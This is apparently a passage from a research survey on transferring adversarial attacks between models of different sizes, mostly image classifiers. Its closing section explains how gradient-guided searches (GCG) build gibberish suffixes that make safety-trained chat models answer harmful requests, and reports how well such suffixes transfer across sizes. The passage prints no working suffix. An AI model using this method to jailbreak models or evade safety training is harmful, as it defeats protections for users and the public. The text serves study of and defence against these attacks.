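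The best noise level also depended on the surrogate. For one-step attacks, it was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. With too little noise, the bumps remain, and with too much, the average no longer reflects the slope near the image. Using 15 for every surrogate may therefore have weakened the attacks made with some of them.

Smoothing barely helped attacks from a surrogate that had learned the task badly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10/255, it raised the success rate of five-step attacks on a DenseNet from 30.6% to 31.3% when the surrogate was LeNet, and from 85.9% to 97.6% when the surrogate was ResNet-20. LeNet's gradient seems to lack the part that accurate networks share, and smoothing cannot add it.

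### Gradient noise in networks of different sizes

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured gradient noise directly in a set of ImageNet models. They computed the gradient at an image and at five copies whose pixel values they had randomly changed by up to 1/255. Each model's score was the average cosine between the original gradient and the other five, which is 1 if the gradient is perfectly stable. A model's score varied by about 0.02 between runs.

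Across designs, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how noisy a gradient is. ResNet-18 scored 0.83 and ResNet-50 scored 0.64, so the deeper network had the noisier gradient, as the hypothesis requires. But VGG-16, with about 12 times as many parameters as ResNet-18, scored 0.84. Three models with 87 to 89 million parameters each scored 0.90 (the vision transformer ViT-B/16), 0.87 (the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B), and 0.36 (Swin-B). Jiang and Chen suspect that Swin-B's gradient is so unstable because of the way it divides an image into shifting windows, but they did not test this.

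*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* measured a related quantity, curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the image changes, for five CIFAR-10 networks. ResNet-18, the best surrogate of the five, had the lowest curvature throughout training. It has fewer layers than DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet or MobileNetV2 but more parameters than any of them, so the surrogate with the lowest curvature was one of the largest by parameter count.

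### Stopping the surrogate's training early

Training time also changes the curvature of a surrogate whose size is fixed. In the undertraining experiments, each surrogate trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), with a copy saved after each one. The attacks had a budget of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 13/255. A 20-step attack from a fully trained ResNet-18 left DenseNet-121 with 21.6% accuracy, and the same attack from the best partly trained ResNet-18 left it with 2.1%. The best epoch was almost always the same for every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models they have.

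On ImageNet, undertraining removed ResNet-18's lead over a much deeper surrogate. The table gives the target's accuracy after a momentum attack, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Target | From ResNet-18: fully trained → undertrained | From DenseNet-121: fully trained → undertrained |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 24.1% → 18.3% | 30.7% → 18.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 15.6% → 11.6% | 21.3% → 11.3% |
| SENet18 | 5.5% → 2.3% | 18.1% → 6.0% |

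ResNet-18 remained the better surrogate only against SENet18, which is a modified ResNet-18. Comparing only fully trained networks would have made the shallower surrogate look better against all three targets.

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's gradient similarity to the targets jumped after epoch 30 and often stayed high until the end of training, while transfer got worse again. Curvature followed transfer more closely, reaching a low point near the epoch with the best transfer and then rising. The exception was MobileNetV2, whose curvature did not dip and whose attacks gained little from undertraining.

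Momentum helps an iterated attack escape small peaks in the loss, so it should help more when the loss has more of them. As each surrogate trained, the momentum attack's advantage over the plain attack rose with curvature, with an average correlation of 0.86. For ResNet-18, the smoothest surrogate, the two attacks did equally well at the best epoch.

A regression on gradient similarity and curvature, with a separate constant for each surrogate architecture, explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack. The constants ranged from about 14 to 27 percentage points. The regression therefore shows that noise matters as a given network trains, but it accounts for differences between architectures only through the constants.

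In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) linked the best point to stop training the surrogate to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 50 and 100. Transfer to each of ten targets was best between epochs 51 and 55. When they cut the rate only once, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, transfer peaked just after the cut, though the peak was smaller for the cut at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate there was no peak. The CIFAR-10 surrogates in the undertraining experiments had their first cut at epoch 30, in the middle of the range where a partly trained ResNet-18 transferred best to another ResNet-18.

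Sharpness fell abruptly each time the learning rate was cut. Sharpness measures how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change, whereas an attacker raises the loss by changing the image. After each cut, the training loss kept falling while sharpness slowly rose again, and transfer declined. Gubri and colleagues interpret this as the network settling into a narrow solution too specific to that network.

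They also tested a competing explanation, that networks first learn robust features, which survive small changes to the image, and only later learn brittle ones, which transfer less well. They trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly brittle ones. Transfer from both peaked at about the same epochs and then declined. If the competing explanation were right, transfer from the surrogate trained mostly on brittle features should have kept improving.

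If sharpness is the problem, training that avoids it should help. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions whose neighbours also have low loss. In tests by Gubri and colleagues, SAM surrogates beat early-stopped ones by up to 28.8 percentage points.

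### Mildly robust surrogates

Adversarial training also smooths a network's gradient, but training on larger perturbations does not always make a better surrogate. Jiang and Chen used as surrogates public versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training budget, the size of the perturbations in their training images. They attacked 500 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255 and counted every image that Swin-B then misclassified. The middle column, which comes from a separate measurement, gives the squared length of the stable part of the gradient divided by the squared length of the noise.

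| Training budget, out of 255 | Signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient | Transfer rate to Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 1.0 | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 88.4% |
| 1 | 62.6 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 51.6 | 78.4% |
| 4 | 39.6 | 62.2% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 44.4% |

Training with a very small budget more than doubled the transfer rate without adding parameters. Among networks with the same architecture, those with a higher gradient signal-to-noise ratio also had higher transfer rates, except that the last two networks swap places between the two rankings.

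Noise may not fully explain why transfer falls again at larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. They measured smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss in any direction around an image, averaged over images, and gradient similarity by the cosine used throughout. Their surrogates were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As the training budget grew, curvature fell quickly and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to normally trained targets kept falling. A little adversarial training therefore provides most of the smoothness while reducing similarity only slightly.

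They suggest that similarity falls because adversarial training changes the data the network learns from. To test this, they altered the training data in other ways. Label smoothing, which replaces a single label with a distribution over classes, made the surrogates smoother on both datasets but made their attacks weaker. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, attacks from a normally trained ResNet-18 fooled a ResNet-50 79.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for attacks from surrogates trained with label smoothing. The cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and a VGG-16's fell from 0.141 to 0.047, and the added smoothness did not make up for this loss of alignment.

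Mixing training images together had an even larger effect. At the strongest settings, the two mixing methods reduced the transfer rate to 31.3% and 19.5%. Developers often use such methods to improve accuracy. If they use them more for large models than for small ones, attacks from large surrogates will transfer less well for reasons unrelated to size. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the usual way of training vision transformers is partly responsible for their poor transfer.

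Similarity generally predicted transfer better than smoothness did. When the target was a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation with transfer at a budget of 4/255 was 0.91 for similarity and 0.54 for smoothness. At 16/255, it was about 0.75 for both. Zhang and colleagues explain that the gradient at the original image is enough to guide a short step, but a longer path requires a gradient that changes little along the way. On ImageNette, similarity was the stronger predictor at every budget.

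This also limits the claim that simpler surrogates attack better. Penalising large input gradients gave smoother networks than SAM did, but the SAM surrogates transferred better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 and worse in 11 of 12 on ImageNette. Combining SAM with a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to the image gave surrogates that were both smooth and well aligned. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks from these surrogates fooled the ResNet-50 98.6% of the time.

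### The TRS bounds

The lower bound on transfer in *TRS*, $C - k\sqrt{1-R_{\min}}$, depends on smoothness as well as on alignment. Zhang and colleagues restate it with the curvature around actual images in place of a limit that must hold everywhere. $C$ is smaller when either model makes more errors on clean images, when the attack fails more often on the surrogate, and when the surrogate's loss is more curved. Curvature enters through the penalty

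$$\frac{\bar{\sigma}_S\,\epsilon^2}{2}$$

in which $\bar{\sigma}_S$ is the highest curvature of the surrogate's loss at any image. Like the error of the linear approximation, the penalty grows with the square of the budget, which fits the finding that smoothness matters more for larger perturbations on CIFAR-10.

The bound is too loose to rank surrogates. It gives no guarantee for most of the digit classifiers, or for ResNet-18 and VGG-16, whose average alignment is only 0.141. Yet the measured transfer rate to a VGG-16 at 8/255 was 71.4%.

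In the *TRS* upper bound, which covers models with badly aligned gradients, smoothness works against the attacker. It can help with well-aligned gradients and hurt with badly aligned ones because, when curvature is low, the gradient at the original image stays accurate along the whole perturbation. The attack is then reliable if the surrogate is well aligned with the target, and reliably weak if it is badly aligned.

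### Random resizing and the Scissors Effect

Many transfer attacks use input diversity. At each step, with a fixed probability, the attacker resizes the image at random and pads it back to full size before computing the gradient. Over many steps, this averages the gradient over different versions of the image, much as Wu and colleagues averaged it over noisy copies. Researchers commonly use input diversity with every surrogate.

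Jiang and Chen found that resizing images during an attack improves transfer from normally trained surrogates and reduces it from adversarially trained ones. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, using one ResNet-50 of each kind, and averaged over four targets. Resizing at every step raised the transfer rate of the normally trained surrogate from 44.0% to 58.6% and lowered that of the adversarially trained one from 76.0% to 65.7%. Both effects grew with the probability of resizing. The adversarially trained surrogate still transferred better, but a developer who tested a model using that surrogate with resizing would overestimate the model's safety.

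They explain that resizing changes the direction of any network's gradient, which is a drawback, while averaging removes noise, which helps only if there is noise to remove. They estimated both effects from 20 random transformations per image. Resizing displaced the gradients of the two networks by similar amounts, 93% and 92% of their length. Averaging reduced the gradient's variance to 6% of a single untransformed gradient's variance for the normally trained network, but the figure was 138% for the robust one because the random transformations added more variation than averaging removed.

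Among ResNet-50s with different training budgets, resizing raised the transfer rate by 13.0 points with normal training but lowered it by 5.5 points at a budget of only 0.5/255. The largest drop was 12.5 points, at a budget of 2/255. Gradient noise does not explain the result for the network trained at 8/255. Its gradient was as noisy as a normally trained network's, so resizing should have helped, but it lowered the transfer rate by 6.6 points. Jiang and Chen present noise only as a candidate mechanism. The effect of resizing was also much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it changed no surrogate's transfer rate by more than 1.5 points at the default setting.

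The choice of attack can therefore change which surrogate looks best. In another of their tests, resizing added 23.3 points to attacks from Swin-B, which has a very noisy gradient, but 13.2 points to attacks from ViT-B/16, which has almost the same number of parameters. Input diversity should favour the larger of two surrogates if its gradient is noisier.

### How much of the size effect is noise

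Changing how a ResNet-50 was trained shifted its transfer rate by 47 points, while replacing ResNet-34 with ResNet-152 shifted the rate by at most about 6. Smoothness clearly affects transfer when size is fixed, but how much it explains the effect of size is harder to establish. The studies of training methods kept the architecture fixed or gave each architecture its own constant, and the measurements across architectures compared networks that also differed in design and training recipe.

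In the simple model, noise lowers a surrogate's alignment with every target by the same factor, so it could make a large surrogate worse overall but could not make it worse against one target and better against another. The smoothing results for the two ResNets are consistent with this. Smoothing improved ResNet-152's position relative to ResNet-34 by 2.4 to 4.3 points against every target. But relative to ResNet-34, ResNet-152 still did better against DenseNet-121 than against the VGG networks, by about 7 points before smoothing and 7 to 9 points after it.

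Gradient noise can therefore explain part of the small surrogate's advantage, but not why that advantage depends on the target. The dependence may come from similar architectures, since ResNets and DenseNets both have connections that skip layers and VGG networks do not. A very deep ResNet may have more in common with a DenseNet than a shallow ResNet does, and averaging over noisy copies would not remove that similarity.

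## Small to large versus large to small within one family

Two networks from one family share most of their design, so comparing them avoids many of the architectural differences between, for example, a VGG network and a ResNet. The gradient alignment between them is also roughly the same in both directions. If attacks transfer better in one direction, the two networks must differ in how well they work as surrogates, how vulnerable they are as targets, or both.

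Wu and colleagues tested both directions for five pairs of ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 15/255. As before, the rates cover 5,000 images and include attacks that failed on the surrogate. The iterated attack took five steps for the first three pairs and 100 for the other two.

| Pair | Iterated: small to large | Iterated: large to small | One step: small to large | One step: large to small |
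|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-101 | 43.4% | 57.2% | 36.9% | 48.5% |
| DenseNet-121, DenseNet-161 | 73.6% | 78.5% | 38.5% | 43.4% |
| VGG-13, VGG-16 | 90.7% | 91.1% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-152 | 46.5% | 57.2% | 38.4% | 45.4% |
| VGG-13, VGG-19 | 90.6% | 92.0% | 54.2% | 62.2% |

Attacks transferred better from the larger network to the smaller one in all ten comparisons. The gap is 13.8 points for the iterated attack on ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, but only 0.4 for VGG-13 and VGG-16, which could easily be chance in a sample of 5,000 images. The other gaps are too large for the choice of images to explain. However, there is only one trained network of each size, and Katzir and Elovici found that retraining alone changes which attacks succeed.

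The pairs also differ in more than depth. DenseNet-161 has wider layers than DenseNet-121, and Su and colleagues list 29.0 million parameters for DenseNet-161 and 8.2 million for DenseNet-121. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use a simpler block than ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The VGG networks isolate depth best, but they hardly differ in parameter count.

Many studies of model size test transfer only from small models to large ones. In *Defense That Attacks*, for example, attacks crafted on an adversarially trained ViT-Tiny reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ViT-Base, which has more than ten times as many parameters, to 11.95%.

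### Depth on smaller images

On handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues found the opposite. They varied only the number of hidden layers, from none (about 8,000 parameters) to eight (2.15 million), and used a one-step attack with a perturbation budget of 40/255.

| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | No hidden layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No hidden layer** | – | 62.9% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
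| **2 layers** | 52.9% | – | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| **4 layers** | 47.3% | 43.1% | – | 44.8% |
| **8 layers** | 31.2% | 29.2% | 29.0% | – |

All six pairs transferred better from the shallower network to the deeper one. Attacks from the network without hidden layers fooled the eight-layer network 64.4% of the time, compared with 31.2% in the reverse direction. For any one surrogate, the rate varied by less than 5 points across targets, but for a single target it varied by up to 34 points across surrogates.

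There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. A network without hidden layers is a linear classifier, and linear classifiers usually misclassify about 8% of the MNIST test images. Wu and colleagues report over 98% accuracy for all their networks, but this probably does not apply to the one without hidden layers, so some of its errors as a target may not be due to the attack. Gradient masking may also have weakened the one-step attacks built on the deepest networks, which would make those networks look like poor surrogates.

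On CIFAR-10, attacks transferred better from the smaller model to the larger one in one of three ResNet pairs. With a one-step attack and a perturbation budget of 10/255, the transfer rate was 70.4% from ResNet-20 to ResNet-44 and 65.4% in reverse. It was 64.0% from ResNet-20 to ResNet-56 and 66.2% in reverse, and 57.1% from ResNet-44 to ResNet-56 and 62.9% in reverse.

### Separating surrogate from target

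These reversals are less puzzling because the difference in transfer between the two directions equals the networks' difference in strength as surrogates minus their difference in vulnerability as targets. If attacks transfer more easily from the larger network to the smaller one, the smaller network's extra vulnerability as a target exceeds any advantage it has as a surrogate, so the larger network isn't necessarily the better surrogate.

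A third network, C, helps separate the two parts. Comparing how well attacks from A and B transfer to C estimates the difference between A and B as surrogates, and comparing how well attacks from C transfer to A and B estimates the difference between them as targets. If C is closer to A than to B, both estimates are too high by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels the error.

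The next table applies this method to Wu and colleagues' results. The third networks are the ones with other designs on ImageNet, the two-layer and four-layer networks on MNIST, and ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet rows use the iterated attack. All values are in percentage points, and the last two columns are positive when small-to-large transfer is easier.

| Pair | Smaller network's lead as surrogate | Smaller network's extra weakness as target | Estimated gap | Measured gap |
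|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 and 8 hidden layers | 33.8 | 3.0 | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and 56 | 7.5 | 8.3 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 and 101 | 5.8 | 11.5 | −5.7 | −13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 and 161 | 2.0 | 6.2 | −4.2 | −4.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 and 152 | 3.8 | 10.5 | −6.7 | −10.7 |
| ImageNet, VGG-13 and 16 | −0.5 | 2.2 | −2.7 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet, VGG-13 and 19 | −2.6 | 5.1 | −7.7 | −1.4 |

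The estimated gap has the right sign in all seven pairs, although it differs from the measured gap by 8 points for ResNet-18 and ResNet-101. The smaller network was the easier target in every pair. It was also the better surrogate in five pairs, and in four of those five, transfer was still easier from large to small. An attacker who saw only that ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-18 more often than the reverse might choose ResNet-101 as the surrogate. Using ResNet-101 instead of ResNet-18 would have lowered the success rate against the four networks of other designs by 5.8 points on average.

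Wu and colleagues call the earlier finding that larger networks are more robust the dual of their finding about surrogates. The two effects oppose each other when the surrogate and target differ in size. On MNIST the surrogate effect was much larger than the target effect, but on ImageNet the target effect was larger.

Su and colleagues found a similar target effect when they attacked models directly. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, fooling a deeper network took a slightly larger change to the most-altered pixel.

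Another way to isolate the target effect is to use a mid-sized surrogate from the family. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) built iterated attacks on ViT-B/16 with a budget of 16/255. These fooled the smaller ViT-S/16 57.58% of the time and the larger ViT-L/16 36.36%. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters as ViT-S, and ViT-L has about three and a half times as many as ViT-B, so the two size gaps are similar. The rates count only attacks that fooled the surrogate, which all of them did. The other five attack methods tested on this surrogate also fooled ViT-S more often than ViT-L.

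Some of that difference may come from mistakes the targets would make without an attack, because the images were chosen to be ones that all the surrogates, but not necessarily all the targets, classified correctly. Such mistakes can account for only a small part of the 21-point gap, though, because attacks from a ResNet-50 fooled ViT-S only 3.82% of the time, and that figure includes them.

*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports a different pattern for graph convolutional networks, which classify each node in a graph by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Among models with two, three and four layers, the two-layer model was the best surrogate and the four-layer model was the easiest target, so both effects favour transfer from small to large. Depth may matter differently here because each added layer lets a node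 receive information from one step further away, giving an attacker more places from which to influence it.

### Gradient size in networks of equal size

In the first-order formula, an attack gains more against the network with the larger input gradient. In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019), Adam, Smirnov and colleagues tested whether this explains why transfer differs between the two directions. They used pairs of LeNet digit classifiers with about 60,000 parameters each, so there was no size gap.

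The two networks in each pair, M1 and M2, started from the same random weights, but a penalty during training pushed the gradients of their correct-class probabilities to different lengths. M1's gradient always had a length of 0.1, and M2's had a length between 0.5 and 7. Adam and colleagues trained ten pairs for each setting and attacked 1,000 test images with an iterated attack. The table gives average transfer rates, which appear to cover only attacks that fooled the surrogate.

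| Gradient length of M2 | M1 to M2 | M2 to M1 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 82.3% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 56.0% | 27.4 |
| 3 | 78.3% | 27.8% | 50.5 |
| 5 | 75.7% | 17.6% | 58.1 |
| 7 | 76.8% | 14.3% | 62.5 |

The gap between the two directions of transfer grows with the difference in gradient length. Adam and colleagues also fitted a quadratic curve to the transfer rate as a function of "the 2nd model's" gradient length, with an R² of 0.93. The second model must be M2, since M1's gradient length never changes. The curve evidently describes transfer from M2 to M1, because it falls as the gradient grows, while transfer from M1 to M2 barely changes. The R² therefore measures how well gradient length predicts transfer from M2 to M1, not the gap between the two directions.

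The sign of the gap agrees with the first-order formula, since attacks work better on the network with the larger gradient. But the formula does not correctly predict which of the two rates changes. M1's gradient is the same in every row, and the length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so transfer from M2 to M1 should stay constant unless the alignment changes. Instead, it fell by 68 points. Transfer from M1 to M2 should have risen as M2's gradient grew, but it fell slightly.

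One explanation is that the two networks' gradients became less aligned as M2's gradient grew. Attacks on M1 would then weaken, while for attacks on M2, the larger gradient would roughly offset the poorer alignment. This would match the results of Demontis and colleagues on digit classifiers, where models with larger gradients were both easier targets and worse surrogates. Adam and colleagues left the angle between the gradients out of this analysis because they expected it to affect both directions of transfer about equally.

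They also argue that unequal gradients always make transfer asymmetric, but the first row is a counterexample. M2's gradient was five times as long as M1's, but the two transfer rates were almost identical.

The test conditions were unusual. Adam and colleagues chose a budget of 1.0, which lets each pixel take any value, to get high success rates. The shared starting weights may also have greatly increased transfer. With the same attack, ordinary pairs with different starting weights had transfer rates of only 27% and 31%, although those networks also trained for fewer epochs.

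If larger networks have smaller input gradients, as Sun and colleagues found when they widened theirs, the formula predicts that attacks transfer more easily from large to small than the reverse. That matches the ImageNet pairs but not the MNIST ones. Wu and colleagues did not report the size of their networks' gradients, so it is unclear whether gradient size explains either result.

### Generated targeted perturbations

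The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks transfer better one way than the other, but it can still make transfer harder both ways. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) found signs of this with targeted attacks in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*. They train a second network, the generator, to turn any photograph into an attacked one, instead of optimising each image separately.

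With the surrogate's weights fixed, the generator is trained to make the surrogate's outputs for attacked photographs resemble its outputs for real pictures of the chosen class, such as fire trucks. The training also keeps those outputs stable when the photographs are rotated, cropped or recoloured. The perturbation budget is 16/255. Naseer and colleagues count how many of 49,950 validation images the target assigns to the chosen class and average the result over ten classes. The count includes images that did not fool the surrogate.

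Within the ResNet and VGG families, they report that transfer from a smaller network to a larger one gets harder as the size gap grows. They say the same trend holds from larger to smaller networks, but describe it as attack strength that "will increase with the disparity between models". In their own example, transfer was weaker across the larger gap, since attacks from ResNet-152 transferred better to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18. They presumably meant that the difficulty increases.

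Read this way, the example is evidence for a distance effect. Naseer and colleagues consider ResNet-18 easier to fool than ResNet-50, so a target effect alone would have given the reverse order. But ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 also use the same kind of block, while ResNet-18 uses a simpler one. This difference in design may matter more than the difference in size.

Yu and colleagues' results for DeiT, a family with the same layout as the ViTs but different training, also suggest that the size gap affects transfer. Attacks from ResNet-50 fooled the smallest DeiT most often and the largest least often with all nine methods tested. Iterated attacks from ViT-B/16 reversed the order, fooling the tiny version 25.58% of the time, the small one 27.64% and the base one, which has the surrogate's architecture, 29.54%. Four of the six methods tested with ViT-B/16 gave this order. The differences are small,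 but they suggest that matching the surrogate's size can make up for a larger target's greater resistance.

### Rates too high to compare

Transfer within a family is often so successful that the two directions look the same. Su and colleagues found that untargeted iterated attacks transferred between different depths of ResNet, DenseNet or VGG almost 100% of the time at their largest budget, about 77/255. These rates include attacks that failed on the surrogate. The seven same-family pairs could have been a useful test of direction, but at that budget there was almost no room for a difference.

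Stronger attacks have the same effect at ordinary budgets. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that attacks built on ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-101 96.7% of the time with one image transformation per step and 99.3% with two. Wu and colleagues' five-step attack had a 43.4% success rate for the same pair of designs. Attacks from ResNet-101 to ResNet-18 could beat the 99.3% rate by at most 0.7 points.

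When success rates approach 100%, comparing failure rates can reveal some of the asymmetry that success rates hide. For VGG-13 and VGG-19, the gap in success between the two directions was 8.0 points with the one-step attack and only 1.4 points with the 100-step attack. But the ratio of failure rates barely changed. Small-to-large attacks failed 1.21 times as often as large-to-small ones with one step (45.8% against 37.8%) and 1.18 times as often with 100 steps (9.4% against 8.0%).

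When Wu and colleagues averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the image, the failure rates for this pair fell to 3.6% and 3.9%, and their order reversed. The difference is 15 images out of 5,000, so the reversal means little.

Averaging cut the failure rate of attacks from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152 by half, from 53.5% to 26.9%, and that of attacks from ResNet-152 to ResNet-34 by two thirds, from 42.8% to 14.4%. The gap between the two directions widened from 10.7 points to 12.5. One would expect this if the deeper network's noisier gradient had been weakening its attacks.

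Very low success rates can also hide an asymmetry. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, an ordinary targeted iterative attack built on ResNet-50 made ResNet-152 give the chosen label only 1.86% of the time, so the rate in the reverse direction could hardly be lower. Their generator raised the rate to 80.56%, which leaves room for the reverse rate to be higher or lower.

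## Gibberish suffixes across language-model sizes

A gibberish suffix is a string of tokens that makes no sense to a reader but changes a language model's behaviour when an attacker adds it to a prompt. Researchers mostly test whether these suffixes can make a chat model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. They usually build the suffix on an open model with a few billion parameters and try it on other models. The questions about size are the same as for images, but they are harder to answer because safety training often varies with size.

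### How the search works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, as an image classifier's loss does with respect to pixels. The attacker picks a loss that falls as the unwanted answer becomes more likely and searches for a string that lowers that loss.

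With an image, the attacker could now move a small distance along the gradient. With text, a small move almost never ends at the embedding of a real token. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, use the gradient to rank possible replacements instead. If the current token has the embedding $e$, a candidate has the embedding $e'$, and the gradient at that position is $g$, swapping the tokens changes the loss by about

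$$\Delta J \approx (e' - e) \cdot g$$

This is the same first-order formula as for images, except that the attacker must choose the perturbation from a finite list. Computing the estimate for every token in the vocabulary takes little compute.

The estimate is often poor because replacing one token with another is a large step. The search therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then computes the real loss for each candidate. Suppose the estimated change is −3 for one token and −2 for another, but the real changes are −0.5 and −1.5. The search keeps the second token, although the gradient ranked the first one higher. It repeats this many times at different positions in the string. The procedure doesn't reward readable text, so the result is usually gibberish.

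In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted this search to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Most of the later experiments use their version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

Text attacks have no perturbation budget in the sense used for images, so the length of the added string takes its place. Wallace and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Adding one word cut its accuracy on positive reviews from about 86% to 46%, and adding ten words cut it to 13%. A fair comparison of suffixes from two surrogates therefore requires suffixes of similar length.

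*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a defence, points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so there are over $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. A search tries very few of them, and two searches on the same model can end with suffixes of very different quality. If an experiment builds only a few suffixes on each surrogate, the differences between surrogates may be due to luck as much as size.

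The third complication is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A target with a different tokenizer may split the suffix into different tokens from the ones the attacker optimised. The two models' input gradients then don't refer to the same set of tokens, so there is no simple equivalent of the gradient alignment that researchers measure for images. Different sizes of one model family usually share a tokenizer, so comparing them is a better test of the effect of size.

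### From a small GPT-2 to a larger one

Wallace and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used the version with 117 million parameters to build a six-token trigger, their term for such a string whether it comes before or after the rest of the prompt. When they placed the trigger before the user's text, 63% of 100 samples from that version contained an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger produced explicit racism in 58% of samples from the version with 345 million parameters.

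If the second figure also comes from 100 samples, the 5-point difference is less than one standard error, so the trigger may have worked equally well on both models. However, the test covered only one trigger and one direction of transfer. It was also easier than an attack on a current chat model, because GPT-2 just continues a text and has no safety training. The trigger only had to steer the subject and tone.

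Other experiments by Wallace and colleagues suggest why triggers can transfer so easily between models trained on the same data. One used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They searched for one-word triggers on two models and tested them on a third that used a different kind of embedding. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, the triggers cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to an average of 0.6%, as large a drop as on the two surrogates. The trigger words appear mostly with a particular label in SNLI. All three models had apparently learned to associate these words with that label, so triggers that worked on one also worked on the others.

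A reading comprehension test showed that triggers can also overfit the surrogate. A trigger for "who" questions produced the attacker's chosen answer 48.3% of the time on the surrogate, but only 4.2% of the time on a target with different embeddings. A trigger for "why" questions worked 49.7% of the time on this target, and the rate rose to 72.9% when Wallace and colleagues deleted some of the trigger's tokens, chosen by querying the target. The deleted tokens had made the trigger more effective on the surrogate but less effective on the target, much like the part of an image surrogate's gradient that is specific to that surrogate.

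### Surrogates with 7 and 13 billion parameters

Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes built on small open chat models also worked on much better-known commercial ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) lists three sets of surrogates that Zou and colleagues used: Vicuna 7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters; Vicuna 7B and 13B; and both Vicuna models plus the 7B and 13B versions of Guanaco, another chat model. The targets included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose sizes OpenAI has not published.

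The size gap in these attacks is therefore unknown. Comparing the three sets doesn't show the effect of surrogate size either, because the number of surrogates increases with the size of the largest one.

Meade and colleagues tested the same three sets on 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each set they ran three searches, each for one trigger that worked on 25 harmful requests, and then tested the trigger on those same requests. Their measure is the share of requests that the target answers harmfully with the trigger, minus the share without it. A second model judged whether each answer was harmful. The averages include triggers that failed on their own surrogate.

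Triggers from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B, and those from the sets containing only Vicuna models had some effect on Guanaco 7B. The average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. All of these targets have about 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain why the triggers worked on some and not others.

Meade and colleagues also built triggers separately on six models with more rigorous safety training and tested them on the others. The six included Llama 2 7B and 13B and Gemma 2B and 7B. The triggers did not transfer consistently, even within a family, and those built on each Llama 2 model failed on the other. The Llama 2 and Gemma pairs are the study's closest equivalent to the within-family comparisons made for image classifiers, because the models in each pair share a developer and a training method.

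The Llama 2 result is weak evidence about the effect of size, though, because the attack barely worked on the larger model even when that model was the surrogate. Triggers built on Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4.0 percentage points. With three triggers tried on 25 requests each, this amounts to three harmful answers in 75 attempts, all from one trigger. A suffix that does not work on its surrogate has little effect to transfer, and with so few successes, the experiment could fail to detect that transfer from 7B to 13B is several times more likely than the reverse.

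The 24-hour limit on each search may also have put the larger surrogate at a disadvantage. Each step takes roughly twice as much computation on a 13B model as on a 7B one, so the search on the larger model may have completed fewer steps. Meade and colleagues say that some searches did not converge in time, but that they still used more computing power than an average attacker has.

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), whose earlier version had a less cautious title, reports that GCG does not reliably find transferable triggers, but does not claim that none exist. Its experiments reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 that Zou and colleagues had reported, but showed little transfer to GPT-4. The abstract describes the triggers as "not consistently transferable".

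### Safety training at a fixed size

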